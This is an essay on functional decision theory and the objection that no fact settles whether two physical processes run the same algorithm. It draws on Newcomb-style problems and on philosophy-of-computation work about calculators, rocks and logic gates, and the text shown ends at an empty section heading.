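# When two processes run the same algorithm: the indeterminacy objection to functional decision theory

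## What functional decision theory asks, and where sameness of computation enters

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of what it is rational for an agent to do, given her beliefs and aims. It treats the agent as computing a decision function, which is a mathematical function from situations to choices, much as a pocket calculator computes sums. According to FDT, she should pick the output of that function that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to two theories that philosophers had debated for decades. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should pick the act with the best expected causal effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that she should pick the act that would be the best news to learn of.

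The three theories agree when the agent's act correlates only with things it causes. They differ when somebody has predicted the act or somebody else reasons just as the agent does. FDT then counts non-causal correlations with things that compute, or otherwise depend on, the agent's own decision function, and ignores the rest. Critics of FDT doubt that there is always a fact about whether something computes that function or depends on it.

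### Three decision problems

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent faces a transparent box, A, that holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Dollars here measure utility, so twice as many dollars are worth twice as much to the agent. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind. The agent can take only B, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both boxes.

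A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because she can no longer affect what is in B and taking A gets her an extra thousand. A follower of EDT takes only B, because leaving the thousand would be strong evidence that B contains the million. FDT also recommends taking only B, but for a different reason. The agent asks what would be true if her decision function returned "one box". Since the prediction was of that function's output, she supposes that a different output would have meant a different prediction.

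In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way. CDT recommends defecting, because it brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so two followers of CDT get $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperating. FDT does too, because a single course of reasoning is taking place in both rooms and will end the same way in each. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

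In the smoking lesion problem, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, FDT agrees with CDT rather than EDT. The problem imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. The rate among people without the lesion is 1%. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping death from cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot observe whether she has the lesion. CDT recommends smoking because smoking does not cause the cancer. EDT, in its plain form, recommends abstaining because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. FDT recommends smoking because whether she gets cancer does not depend on what her decision function returns.

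| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |

FDT offers the combination in the last column. In both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, a background process that the agent's act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded in 1978 that a rational agent could not both one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. They support the distinction with a thought experiment about binding promises. A follower of CDT who could bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction would do so at once, because the promise causes the million to appear. She would refuse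 to bind herself not to smoke, because that promise would not improve her odds of survival. The thought experiment establishes a difference between the two cases, but it does not yet identify which relation between agent and predictor matters once it is too late to make promises.

### The Newcomb calculation

Followers of all three theories maximise expected utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. They disagree about which probability to use. EDT uses the conditional probability of the outcome given the act. CDT uses the probability of the outcome after an intervention on the act, an idea that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Intervening means setting one variable of a causal model directly, cutting the arrows into it and leaving the rest of the model as it was, so that only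 things downstream of the variable change.

FDT keeps the intervention and moves it. The agent sets the variable that stands for the output of her decision function, written FDT(P, G), where P is her probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this variable to her act and to the prediction. If she sets the output to "one box", the probability that B is full becomes 0.99; if she sets it to "two boxes", it becomes 0.01. So she compares:

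- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

In the graph that goes with CDT, no arrow leads from the act to the prediction. Whatever probability p the agent gives to B's being full, it stays the same under both interventions:

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- two boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two boxes come out ahead by exactly 1,000 for every value of p. (EDT yields the same pair of figures as FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares print 999,000 for EDT's one-box value, but this must be a slip, since their own probabilities give 990,000.)

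The predictor's exact accuracy matters surprisingly little: if she is right with probability r, whichever way the agent chooses, FDT recommends one-boxing whenever r exceeds 0.5005. The recommendation depends almost entirely on whether the graph should include an arrow from the decision function to the prediction. If it does, and r is 0.99, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by 979,000. Without the arrow, the chance that B is full no longer varies with the decision function's output, so FDT's calculation is the same as CDT's and two-boxing comes out ahead by 1,000.

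Applying the same equation to the smoking lesion begins to show how much the agent must already know to draw the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as a change in taste, so that the agent values smoking at 1,000 with the lesion and at −1 without it. Her preferences are among the procedure's inputs, so the graph contains two variables, one for the output of FDT given a taste for smoking and one for its output given a slight distaste. The lesion determines which of them controls her body. An agent who has the taste sets her own variable and leaves the other alone. Smoking is then better by p × 1,000, where p is now her probability of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is badly confused, since it requires an agent who does not know her own desires, and they advise philosophers to drop it. But their model gives one procedure two separate variables when its inputs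 differ slightly, whereas a predictor's model of the agent, which may be much less like her, depends on the agent's own variable. The equation does not determine which treatment a given case calls for, so the agent must already have the answer in her graph, G.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that G is supposed to represent "subjunctive dependence". On their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. Their standard example is two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if the calculators differ in design, though a stray cosmic ray could cause an error in either.

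Two calculators' results can agree without a common cause to explain it. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, so Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays. Her note depends causally on the display, and it also depends subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Their colours match, but a different choice of colour in Paris would have made no difference to the calculator in Tokyo.

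Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy: FDT is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. They also explain the contrast using Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A token is a particular dated event, such as this agent's reaching for both boxes this afternoon, and a type is the general kind, which can have many tokens. A follower of CDT imagines changing the token, her own act, while the prediction stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A follower of FDT imagines changing the type, which changes every token together. She must therefore suppose something impossible, since a function can't return anything other than what it does return. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek lists the lack of a theory of such suppositions among the main challenges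 to FDT.

### Three relations under one name

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the definition to more than it covers. They rely on three different relations in their examples and switch between them without saying so.

The twins in the prisoner's dilemma *compute the same function*, as do the two calculators. This is the relation that the definition mentions.

In Newcomb's problem, however, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the predictor is not literally implementing the agent's decision function, but has an accurate mental representation of it. They then call this representation a twin of the agent inside the predictor's mind, and reason as though she were implementing the function. But representing a function is different from computing it. They allow the representation to be a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper. A full simulation plausibly computes what the agent computes,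 but notes on paper don't compute anything, even if someone uses them to work out what the agent will do.

The scribe's note *depends on the output* of the procedure for adding, though she neither computes the sum nor represents the procedure. The contents of box B likewise depend on an output, though the box performs no calculation. FDT officially uses this relation of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who imagines a different choice should imagine changes in all and only the things that subjunctively depend on the output of her procedure.

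One possible way to connect the three is to say that a thing depends on the output whenever it computes the function, represents it well enough, or is causally downstream of something that does either. This is a natural reading of the examples, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not state it, and "well enough" would need to be defined. They say only that the interdependence is weaker, but still present, when the model is imperfect. Computing the same function, however, is not obviously a matter of degree.

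*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which brought FDT into a leading philosophy journal, stays close to the narrowest relation. It defines subjunctive dependence so that implementations of the same mathematical function have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons", even under counterfactual suppositions. The definition does not mention representations, but an implementation is a physical process that carries out the computation, so it presupposes that one can tell which processes implement which function.

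The drafts of that article are looser and differ from one another. In the conference version, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) wrote that good predictors use "the same or similar decision procedures" as the people they predict. The submitted manuscript of the journal article drops this claim. In it, a personified Death predicts where the agent will go, and he may do so by looking her up in an appointment book, without knowing how she decides. If the book is reliable, its entry depends on the output of her algorithm. This change makes the theory apply to many more predictors, but its application then rests almost entirely on what "depends" means. Both versions acknowledge that there is not yet a full theory of similarity between algorithms, but hold that the right dependencies are clear enough in the cases they discuss.

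Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge this gap. They set aside the question of how an agent finds the subjunctive dependencies, and they call working out their structure from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their equation takes the graph as given. They add in a footnote that they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations, and that they speak of a logical object which several agents implement only to simplify the exposition. One can use FDT without deciding what sort of thing a computation is, just as one can use arithmetic without deciding whether numbers exist. But applying FDT to a case requires knowing whether the predictor's behaviour subjunctively depends on the agent's output, because the arrow in the graph represents that dependence.

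### The indeterminacy objection

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, because which algorithm a process runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs. His example is a pair of calculators that differ only in where they display a minus sign. If he is right, no objective fact distinguishes the correlations that FDT counts from those it ignores. Even a predictor who simulates the agent would be running the agent's algorithm on one interpretation of the symbols and a different algorithm on another, so FDT would recommend taking one box on the first interpretation and two on the second. MacAskill believes that the same problem would arise if FDT required only similar algorithms, and that it would equally affect any account on which one algorithm's output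 depends on that of a different algorithm.

An FDT verdict rests on a chain of steps, and the objection can apply at more than one of them. In Newcomb's problem they are these:

1. Reading a computation off a physical process: what function, if any, do the agent's brain and the predictor's equipment compute?
2. Deciding when two computations are the same: must they share only their outputs, or also the steps by which they reach them?
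3. Linking the predictor to the agent: if she does not run the agent's algorithm, does her prediction still depend on its output?
4. Drawing the graph: which arrows leave the variable for the decision function, and which other things in the world hang from it?
5. Supposing a different output: if the function had returned "two boxes", what else would have been different, and what would have stayed as it is?

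## Whether a physical process runs one definite computation

Identifying the computation a physical process runs requires an encoding, a rule that assigns symbols or values to physical states. For example, the lit segments on a calculator's display represent the number 7 only under such a rule. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that it is indeterminate which computation a process runs because we are free to choose the rule.

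### The two calculators

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not, so its answer to 6288 + 1048 is −7336. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator gives the negative of the sum, and the two devices compute different functions. If people there instead write a minus sign in front of positive results and leave negative ones unmarked, both devices add and differ only in notation.

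The argument from this example to FDT goes as follows:

1. Which function the foreign calculator computes depends on what the minus sign on its display means.
2. Nothing about the calculator itself settles what the sign means.
3. In general, a physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
4. The choice of interpretation is arbitrary.
5. So it is a matter of choice whether a predictor who simulates an agent runs the agent's algorithm.
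6. FDT lets the prediction vary with the agent's decision only if the predictor runs her algorithm or represents it.
7. So FDT recommends one box under one interpretation and two boxes under another.

The claim that nothing about the calculator settles what its signs mean is a little too strong. Suppose that somebody in the foreign land works out 2 + 2, sees −4, and reads it as four. Without clearing the display, she adds 1. If the machine takes up the number as displayed, it adds 1 to −4 and shows the result, −3, with its sign reversed, as 3. On the local reading this means minus three, but the right answer is five. The local reading therefore makes the device a correct adder for single sums but a faulty one for running totals. (A machine that kept the true total in memory and reversed the sign only on the display would not make this error.) So the physical way a device feeds its outputs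 back into its inputs can rule out some encodings.

The choice of interpretation is also not quite arbitrary for calculators, because the foreigners' convention about minus signs is a fact about them. But such conventions help fix the interpretation only of things that people design and use. One critic of FDT pointed out in an online discussion that an engineer may start from a squaring function and build a machine to match, whereas evolution did not start from any function when it produced brains. On this critic's view, a brain's physical dispositions come first, and the function is our summary of what the brain would do given various inputs. MacAskill's premise is therefore more plausible for agents than for the calculators he uses to support it.

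One defender of FDT rejects the premise that what a calculator computes depends on how people interpret it, because different people can interpret it differently. He concludes that the two calculators compute different functions, since one takes 2 + 2 to 4 and the other takes it to −4. But this treats the shapes on the display as the outputs, which is one encoding among others. MacAskill could reply that the shapes, too, are only physical states until somebody gives them a meaning.

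The weakest step in the argument is the move from calculators to FDT, which relies on the claim that the prediction counts under FDT only if the predictor runs or represents the agent's own algorithm.

### A predictor whose output is a voltage

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent and simulates her on a computer. If the simulated agent takes only box B, the program puts a high voltage on a wire. If she takes both boxes, it puts a low voltage there. The wire runs to a machine that places the million in B when the voltage is high and leaves B empty when it is low. Two engineers have each written a manual for the computer. In the first manual, a high voltage stands for "one box" and a low voltage for "two boxes". The second manual has them the other way round. Leaving aside the 1% of cases in which the simulation goes wrong, we have:

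| The agent's function returns | Voltage | First manual | Second manual | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | high | "one box" | "two boxes" | full |
| two boxes | low | "two boxes" | "one box" | empty |

Suppose first that FDT links only processes that compute the same function. Under the first manual, the simulation computes the agent's function, so her graph has an arrow from the function's output to the prediction, and FDT recommends taking one box. Under the second manual, the simulation computes the opposite function, which returns "two boxes" wherever hers returns "one box", so her graph has no such arrow, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. As MacAskill predicts, the agent's choice would depend on which manual she opened, although neither manual affects the money.

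Some statements of FDT suggest this reading. The definition in *Cheating Death in Damascus* covers implementations of the agent's function but does not mention processes that compute its opposite. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT from August 2025, also begins with two systems that compute the same function. In its example, a person predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42, so her prediction and the calculator's answer both depend on the addition function.

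Suppose instead that FDT links whatever depends on the output of the agent's function, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's official formulation. Under the second manual, the simulation returns the opposite of that output, and an opposite depends on the output just as much as a copy does. If her function returned "one box", the simulation would return "two boxes", which in the second manual means a high voltage, and a high voltage fills the box. If her function returned "two boxes", the voltage would be low and the box empty. So FDT recommends taking one box under either manual.

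The reason applies to any encoding *e* that gives each voltage *v* its own name. To apply FDT, the agent needs the probability that B is full if her function returns "one box". Whether B is full depends on *v*, and *v* varies with her function's output in the same way whatever the voltages are called, so *e* does not appear in the calculation. Relabeling the agent's brain states makes no difference either. She is choosing between reaching for B alone and reaching for both boxes, and whichever brain state makes her reach for B alone goes with a high voltage, whatever that state is called.

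Reversing the symbols therefore makes trouble for FDT when it requires sameness of function, and none when it requires dependence.

### Subfunctions, and which way the dependence runs

Defenders of FDT have given a version of this reply in terms of the calculators themselves. They argue that to display −4 for 2 + 2, the foreign calculator must first compute the real answer, 4. It therefore uses the ordinary calculator's function as a subfunction, and both devices depend on that function even though their outputs differ. If 2 + 2 were to equal 5 tomorrow, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5. The same reasoning would apply to a calculator that always displayed the sum plus one.

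One reply in the discussion that followed was that one could just as well say the ordinary calculator depends on the foreign one's function, because it needs −4 before it can drop the sign and display 4.

Inspecting a particular foreign calculator's circuits can settle whether it uses the ordinary sum. If it contains an ordinary adding circuit followed by a component that flips the sign, then the sum is physically present inside it, and bypassing the last component leaves an ordinary calculator. But an engineer could also build a machine that flips the signs of the numbers entered and then adds them. Given 2 + 2, it would add −2 and −2 to get −4 without ever forming 4. The two designs give the same answer to every sum, so the answers alone can't establish that the foreign calculator uses the ordinary sum.

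Another answer to the rejoinder is that the direction makes no difference. On this view, two things are subjunctively dependent if they are not independent across the possible worlds under consideration, given their common inputs. Each calculator's display then fixes the other's, and neither has to come first. This is enough for the voltage case, where the agent needs to know only that the prediction varies with her output. But the definition is too broad, because it also counts the link between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem. Defenders need a relation narrower than correlation, and it is not obvious that mathematics contains one. A participant in the same discussion asked them to treat a function as a set of input-output pairs and say when one such set would depend on another. Addition and negated addition are two such sets, and each completely determines the other.

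MacAskill expects his objection to apply to dependence as well. He does not argue for this separately, and the voltage case counts against it where the results are merely renamed. But that case assumes that the voltage depends on the agent's function, and MacAskill can fairly ask what makes that true. The natural answer is that the simulation computes her function under the first manual's encoding, and the second manual only renames the results. This is reasonable, but it makes the existence of one suitable encoding enough to link a process to the agent, so it matters a great deal which encodings are admissible.

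### The essay of June 2026 and its commenters

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published on the philosophy blog Bentham's Bulldog in June 2026, repeats the calculator example and draws a harsher conclusion. Its author argues that until someone explains when two algorithms are the same and how a change in one would affect another, FDT gives almost no verdicts and is "a collection of suggestions". He adds that defenders can't answer by comparing outputs, because FDT distinguishes processes that share an algorithm from those whose outputs merely agree.

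His main addition is a paradox. An agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her until now. The other player defects, so it seems that she should defect too. But if she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so FDT tells her to cooperate. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. The author expects the objection that she can't be running the other player's algorithm if she bases her choice on what that player does. He therefore stipulates that she doesn't, and asks which act she has most objective reason to perform, given all the facts and not just those she knows.

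The paradox arises only if the choice each player is about to make helps determine which algorithm that player has been running all along. If the players are alike in everything that bears on their choices, face the same situation, and chance plays no part, then his defecting settles that she will defect too, so she cannot cooperate while he defects. Under FDT, she compares both players cooperating with both defecting, and the theory recommends cooperating. If chance does play a part, two players with the same procedure may act differently, just as two fair coins may land differently, so a difference in their actions does not show that their procedures differ. Her reasoning is not circular in either case. The author can still object that cooperating would gain her nothing if the other player has in fact defected, but that objection concerns ignoring settled facts, not the identity of algorithms.

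The example shows that FDT's defenders cannot rely on the outputs to decide which processes run the same algorithm. They need something that the two players share before either acts.

The essay also objects that FDT treats two predictors differently even when their predictions always agree. In the example its commenters discussed, a gene has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. One predictor checks whether the agent has the gene. The other runs a simulation of her that is also 99.9% accurate and errs in exactly the cases where gene and choice do not match. The author held that FDT recommends two-boxing against the first predictor and one-boxing against the second. Several commenters replied that it recommends two-boxing against both. They argued that if the simulation errs exactly when the gene misleads, its result follows the gene whatever the agent decides, so a carrier who took only one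 box would just make her own case one of the errors.

This reply is correct if the simulation and the gene would have matched whatever she chose. If they match only by coincidence among the people tested so far, a different output of her decision function would have shown up in the simulation but not in her genes. FDT would then treat the two predictors differently, but its defenders can accept that, because they hold that an agent should care about what depends on her decision function, not about how often two predictors agree.

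### Clocks, rocks and walls

If one suitable encoding is enough to link a process to the agent, far too many processes may be linked. MacAskill also raises this worry. He observes that almost all accounts of physical computation rely on some mapping from physical states to computational states, and that there can be many such mappings. A process may then run a great many algorithms at the same time. The worry about calculators was instead that no fact seemed to settle whether two processes run the same algorithm.

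Philosophers of mind had been arguing about this for decades. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. John Searle claimed in his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same formal structure as the program.

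A lamp and a clock can illustrate how such mappings work. The lamp has one button and two states, off and on. Pressing the button changes the state, which otherwise stays the same. The clock passes through four states, *c*1 to *c*4, one per second. It also has a button, but the button isn't connected to anything. Someone presses both buttons during the first and third seconds, but not during the second.

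| Moment | Buttons | Lamp | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | off | *c*1 |
| 2 | left alone | on | *c*2 |
| 3 | pressed | on | *c*3 |
| 4 | | off | *c*4 |

Let *c*1 and *c*4 stand for "off", and *c*2 and *c*3 for "on". The clock then goes through the same sequence of states as the lamp. Some labelling would have matched the clock to the lamp whatever the lamp had done, because there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four clock states with two words, one for each of the 16 possible histories of a two-state machine over four moments. Putnam's proof applies the same method to rocks. He assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so its successive states can serve as the ticks of a clock, and we can group them however we like.

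If this were enough to count as running an algorithm, FDT would fail. Every rock and wall would run the agent's decision function, so whenever she considered a different choice, she would have to suppose that all of them were different too.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He argued that a system implements an automaton only if it satisfies the automaton's whole rule, including the transitions it never actually makes. The clock fails this test. If nobody had pressed the buttons during the first second, the lamp would have stayed off, but the clock would still have moved to *c*2, which the labelling maps to "on". This matters for FDT because a decision function assigns a choice to every situation, and an agent encounters very few of them. A system computes the function only if it would also have returned the right choices in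 the others.

Chalmers saw that this requirement is not enough on its own. Suppose the clock also has a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it, and each dial position stands for a different starting state of an automaton without inputs. The clock counts the steps, so one can label each combination of dial position and clock state with the state the automaton would reach from that start after that many steps. If somebody had set the dial differently, the device would have gone through a different and equally correct sequence. A clock and a dial therefore satisfy even the unrealised transitions of any such automaton, though nobody would say they compute anything interesting.

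Chalmers responded by requiring the states to have internal structure. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each overall state consists of several parts, and the rule specifies how each part depends on the others. An implementation must map each part to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the rule specifies. A clock and a dial have no parts that correspond to the many interacting parts of a chess program. Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some simple computation and that many systems implement several, but he denies that every system implements every computation. On his account, few systems will implement a given complicated computation.

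Searle himself thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that emphasised causal relations among a program's states, could block the result about the wall. But he thought a deeper difficulty would remain, because physics does not contain symbols and a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only relative to somebody who treats it as one. This argument is close to MacAskill's point about the minus sign, and it still applies when a system meets Chalmers's requirements.

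### One device, two gates

Some indeterminacy remains, for example in an electronic component with two input wires and one output wire. Its output is high if both inputs are high and low otherwise. Engineers can let high stand for 1 and low for 0, or the reverse.

| Inputs | Output | High = 1 | High = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
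| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Under the first encoding the component computes AND, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. Under the second it computes OR, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1. Neither encoding relies on the kind of trick that made a lamp out of a clock, because the component would behave correctly for every combination of inputs, including those it never receives. It therefore passes Chalmers's test both as an AND gate and as an OR gate. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf examine this sort of case in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) and conclude that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes.

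Swapping 1 and 0 throughout only renames the values, like swapping the two engineers' manuals. If the predictor's last component were such a gate, an agent using FDT could ignore the ambiguity as long as it tracked what depends on its output.

Oron Shagrir described a more troublesome device in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001). The device distinguishes low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10) voltages. It gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output in every other case. If 1 stands for high and 0 for the other two levels, the device computes AND. If 0 stands for low and 1 for the other two, it computes OR. The two encodings differ by more than a swap of labels, because the first groups the middle level with low and the second groups it with high.

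Philippos Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (2022). One concerns how to group physical states into abstract states, and the other how to interpret those abstract states. The difference matters for FDT because the reply about dependence works smoothly only for interpretation. Suppose an agent's brain contained a device like Shagrir's at the point where it settles her choice. The device would compute two functions at once, and neither output would determine the other, since a middle voltage counts as 0 for AND and as 1 for OR. If the agent supposed that the AND function had returned 0, she would not yet know whether the voltage was low or middle. She would have to decide which function was hers before she could draw a graph.

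The voltage's effects can often settle which grouping to use. If the agent takes only box B when the voltage is high, and both boxes when it is middle or low, then the first grouping fits her choice and the second does not. Gualtiero Piccinini argues similarly about computation in general in *Physical Computation* (2015), saying that the way a computing mechanism interacts with its surroundings determines which of several groupings is relevant. In Newcomb's problem, both outputs have effects that can help settle the grouping, since the agent's output moves her hand and the predictor's output determines whether a box is full or empty. The grouping remains open where an output has no particular effect, or where it affects several things that respond to different levels.

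### An economy that mirrors the agent

In MacAskill's example of a surplus mapping, the physical process underlying some aspect of the US economy happens to be isomorphic with the agent's algorithm (it has the same structure). If the agent imagined her algorithm returning a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy as well as a different prediction. The change in the economy would probably alter the value of the outcome, in a way that MacAskill calls clearly irrelevant to her choice. It could also change FDT's verdict, if it favoured taking both boxes strongly enough.

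Whether an account of computation excludes this economy depends on how good the match is. If the match covers only what the economy actually did over some period, it fails Chalmers's first requirement, because the agent would have chosen differently given other inputs, and there is no reason to expect that prices and shipments would have changed correspondingly. A match that assigned labels to states of the whole economy, as in the trick with the clock and dial, would fail his second requirement, because the algorithm's separate parts would have no separate counterparts among firms, banks and warehouses.

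No account based on causal structure excludes an economy that matches perfectly in all these respects, since by hypothesis such an economy has the right causal structure. A commenter on the June 2026 essay, who appealed to Chalmers, was content with that result. He argued that the standard is so demanding that the economy would more or less have to contain a full simulation of a human brain, and he accepted that if it did, his decision would have some bearing on it. The essay's author asked him to suppose that it did, and still doubted that his own defecting would make any difference to the economy. At that point they no longer disagree about computation. An economy that contained a working model of the agent would be in the same position as her twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who thinks she should cooperate with a twin in the next room needs a better reason than the economy's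 strange material to treat it differently.

The model would also have to be applied to the same problem. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares used two variables for one procedure because its inputs differed. By the same rule, a copy of the agent's algorithm in the economy would matter to her choice of boxes only if its input encoded the same decision problem.

These limits protect FDT only if the agent's computation is complicated. The lamp's rule is implemented everywhere, as is any function that takes one situation and returns one of two answers. Chalmers's requirement about interacting parts concerns how a system reaches its outputs, so it would not exclude the economy if two processes counted as running the same computation whenever they shared outputs.

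The requirements rest on causal facts. For example, the lamp would have stayed off if nobody had pressed its button, and anyone can check this by leaving the button alone. Whether one part of an economy responds to another is also a causal fact. A follower of CDT relies on such facts when she says that taking both boxes would not empty B, so she can't dismiss them as matters of interpretation. When MacAskill says that all we have are two physical processes, he leaves out how each would respond to interference, which is enough to tell a lamp from a clock.

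FDT nevertheless relies more on these facts than CDT does. A follower of CDT needs to know what her own act would cause, while a follower of FDT needs to know the causal organisation of her own brain and of every simulator and twin that might matter to her. Once she has established that a simulation is organised as she is, she must still suppose that its output varies with hers. Changing her brain today could not alter a simulation that finished running yesterday, and facts about implementation do not establish that she should imagine the two outputs varying together.

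### Whether other theories need the same fact

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory and commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, calls the indeterminacy a big challenge for FDT, but he thinks it is a challenge for others too. He is happy for FDT to need a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, partly because he thinks he needs such a fact anyway.

In both the theory of mind and anthropic reasoning, Demski needs there to be a fact about what a process computes. On a computationalist view, whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it. Physical facts ultimately settle the matter, but only those that bear on which computation is running, so a system made of different material would also suffer if it ran the same computation. Anyone who denies that there is such a fact can't hold this view, and Demski wonders what they would say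 about consciousness instead. Anthropic reasoning deals with uncertainty about which observer one is. If several beings might have exactly an agent's evidence, she must decide how likely she is to be each of them. On a computationalist view, she can't count them without knowing which physical processes are running a mind like hers.

The argument has force only for people who already accept computationalism. Searle did not, and his claim about the wall was part of his case against treating the brain as a digital computer. FDT and computationalism might also both rely on a fact that doesn't exist. They may not even need quite the same fact. A predictor could forecast an agent's choice with a program that captured how she decides about boxes and omitted the rest of her mental life. A theory of consciousness might imply that the program lacks her experiences, but a proponent of FDT would still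 have to determine whether the prediction depends on her decision function.

Demski also suggests that a Bayesian already regards the probabilities that represent a decision problem as deeply indeterminate, so some further indeterminacy should worry her less than it would someone who expected the facts to determine every probability. He doesn't put much weight on this point, and grants that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

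He agrees with MacAskill about the surplus of mappings, which he calls one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and says a successful account should not have it. Chalmers proposed his requirements to give such an account for the theory of mind, since a computationalist who accepted that a rock runs every program would have to accept that it has every kind of mind. The requirements remove most of the surplus but leave the reversed encodings. Those are not a problem for a theory of mind if experience depends on how a system's states are organised and not on how they are labelled. They are not a problem for FDT either, provided that it links the prediction to the agent by dependence and does not require the two to compute the same function.

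## Same function, same algorithm or same program

Suppose everyone agrees on how to read physical states as symbols, so that it is clear which program each process runs. Two processes may still run different programs that do much the same thing. Whether FDT should link them depends on the grain, or how finely one distinguishes computations.

### Four standards of sameness

Two programs for putting lists in order show the range of possible standards. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, it produces 2, 4, then 2, 3, 4, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Mergesort splits the list into 4, 2 and 3, 1, sorts each half, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two items in front. One can compare such programs in at least four ways:

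- Same text: the programs match character for character. Someone who renames a variable in mergesort has written a different program.
- Same steps: on every input, the programs carry out corresponding operations in the same order. Renaming a variable now makes no difference, but insertion sort and mergesort still differ. On a shuffled list of 1,000 items, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons on average and mergesort fewer than 9,000.
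- Same function: the programs return the same output for every input. By this standard, insertion sort and mergesort are the same.
- Same output here: the programs return the same output for the input at hand. A program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 whatever list it receives is the same as mergesort when the list is 4, 2, 3, 1.

Programs that meet one of these standards also meet the looser ones listed after it. The ordinary standard for "same algorithm" lies somewhere between same text and same function. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats those two as extremes and says that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision". Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean same function, since their definition of subjunctive dependence mentions functions and the calculators in their example may differ in design.

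### The twin dilemma under each standard

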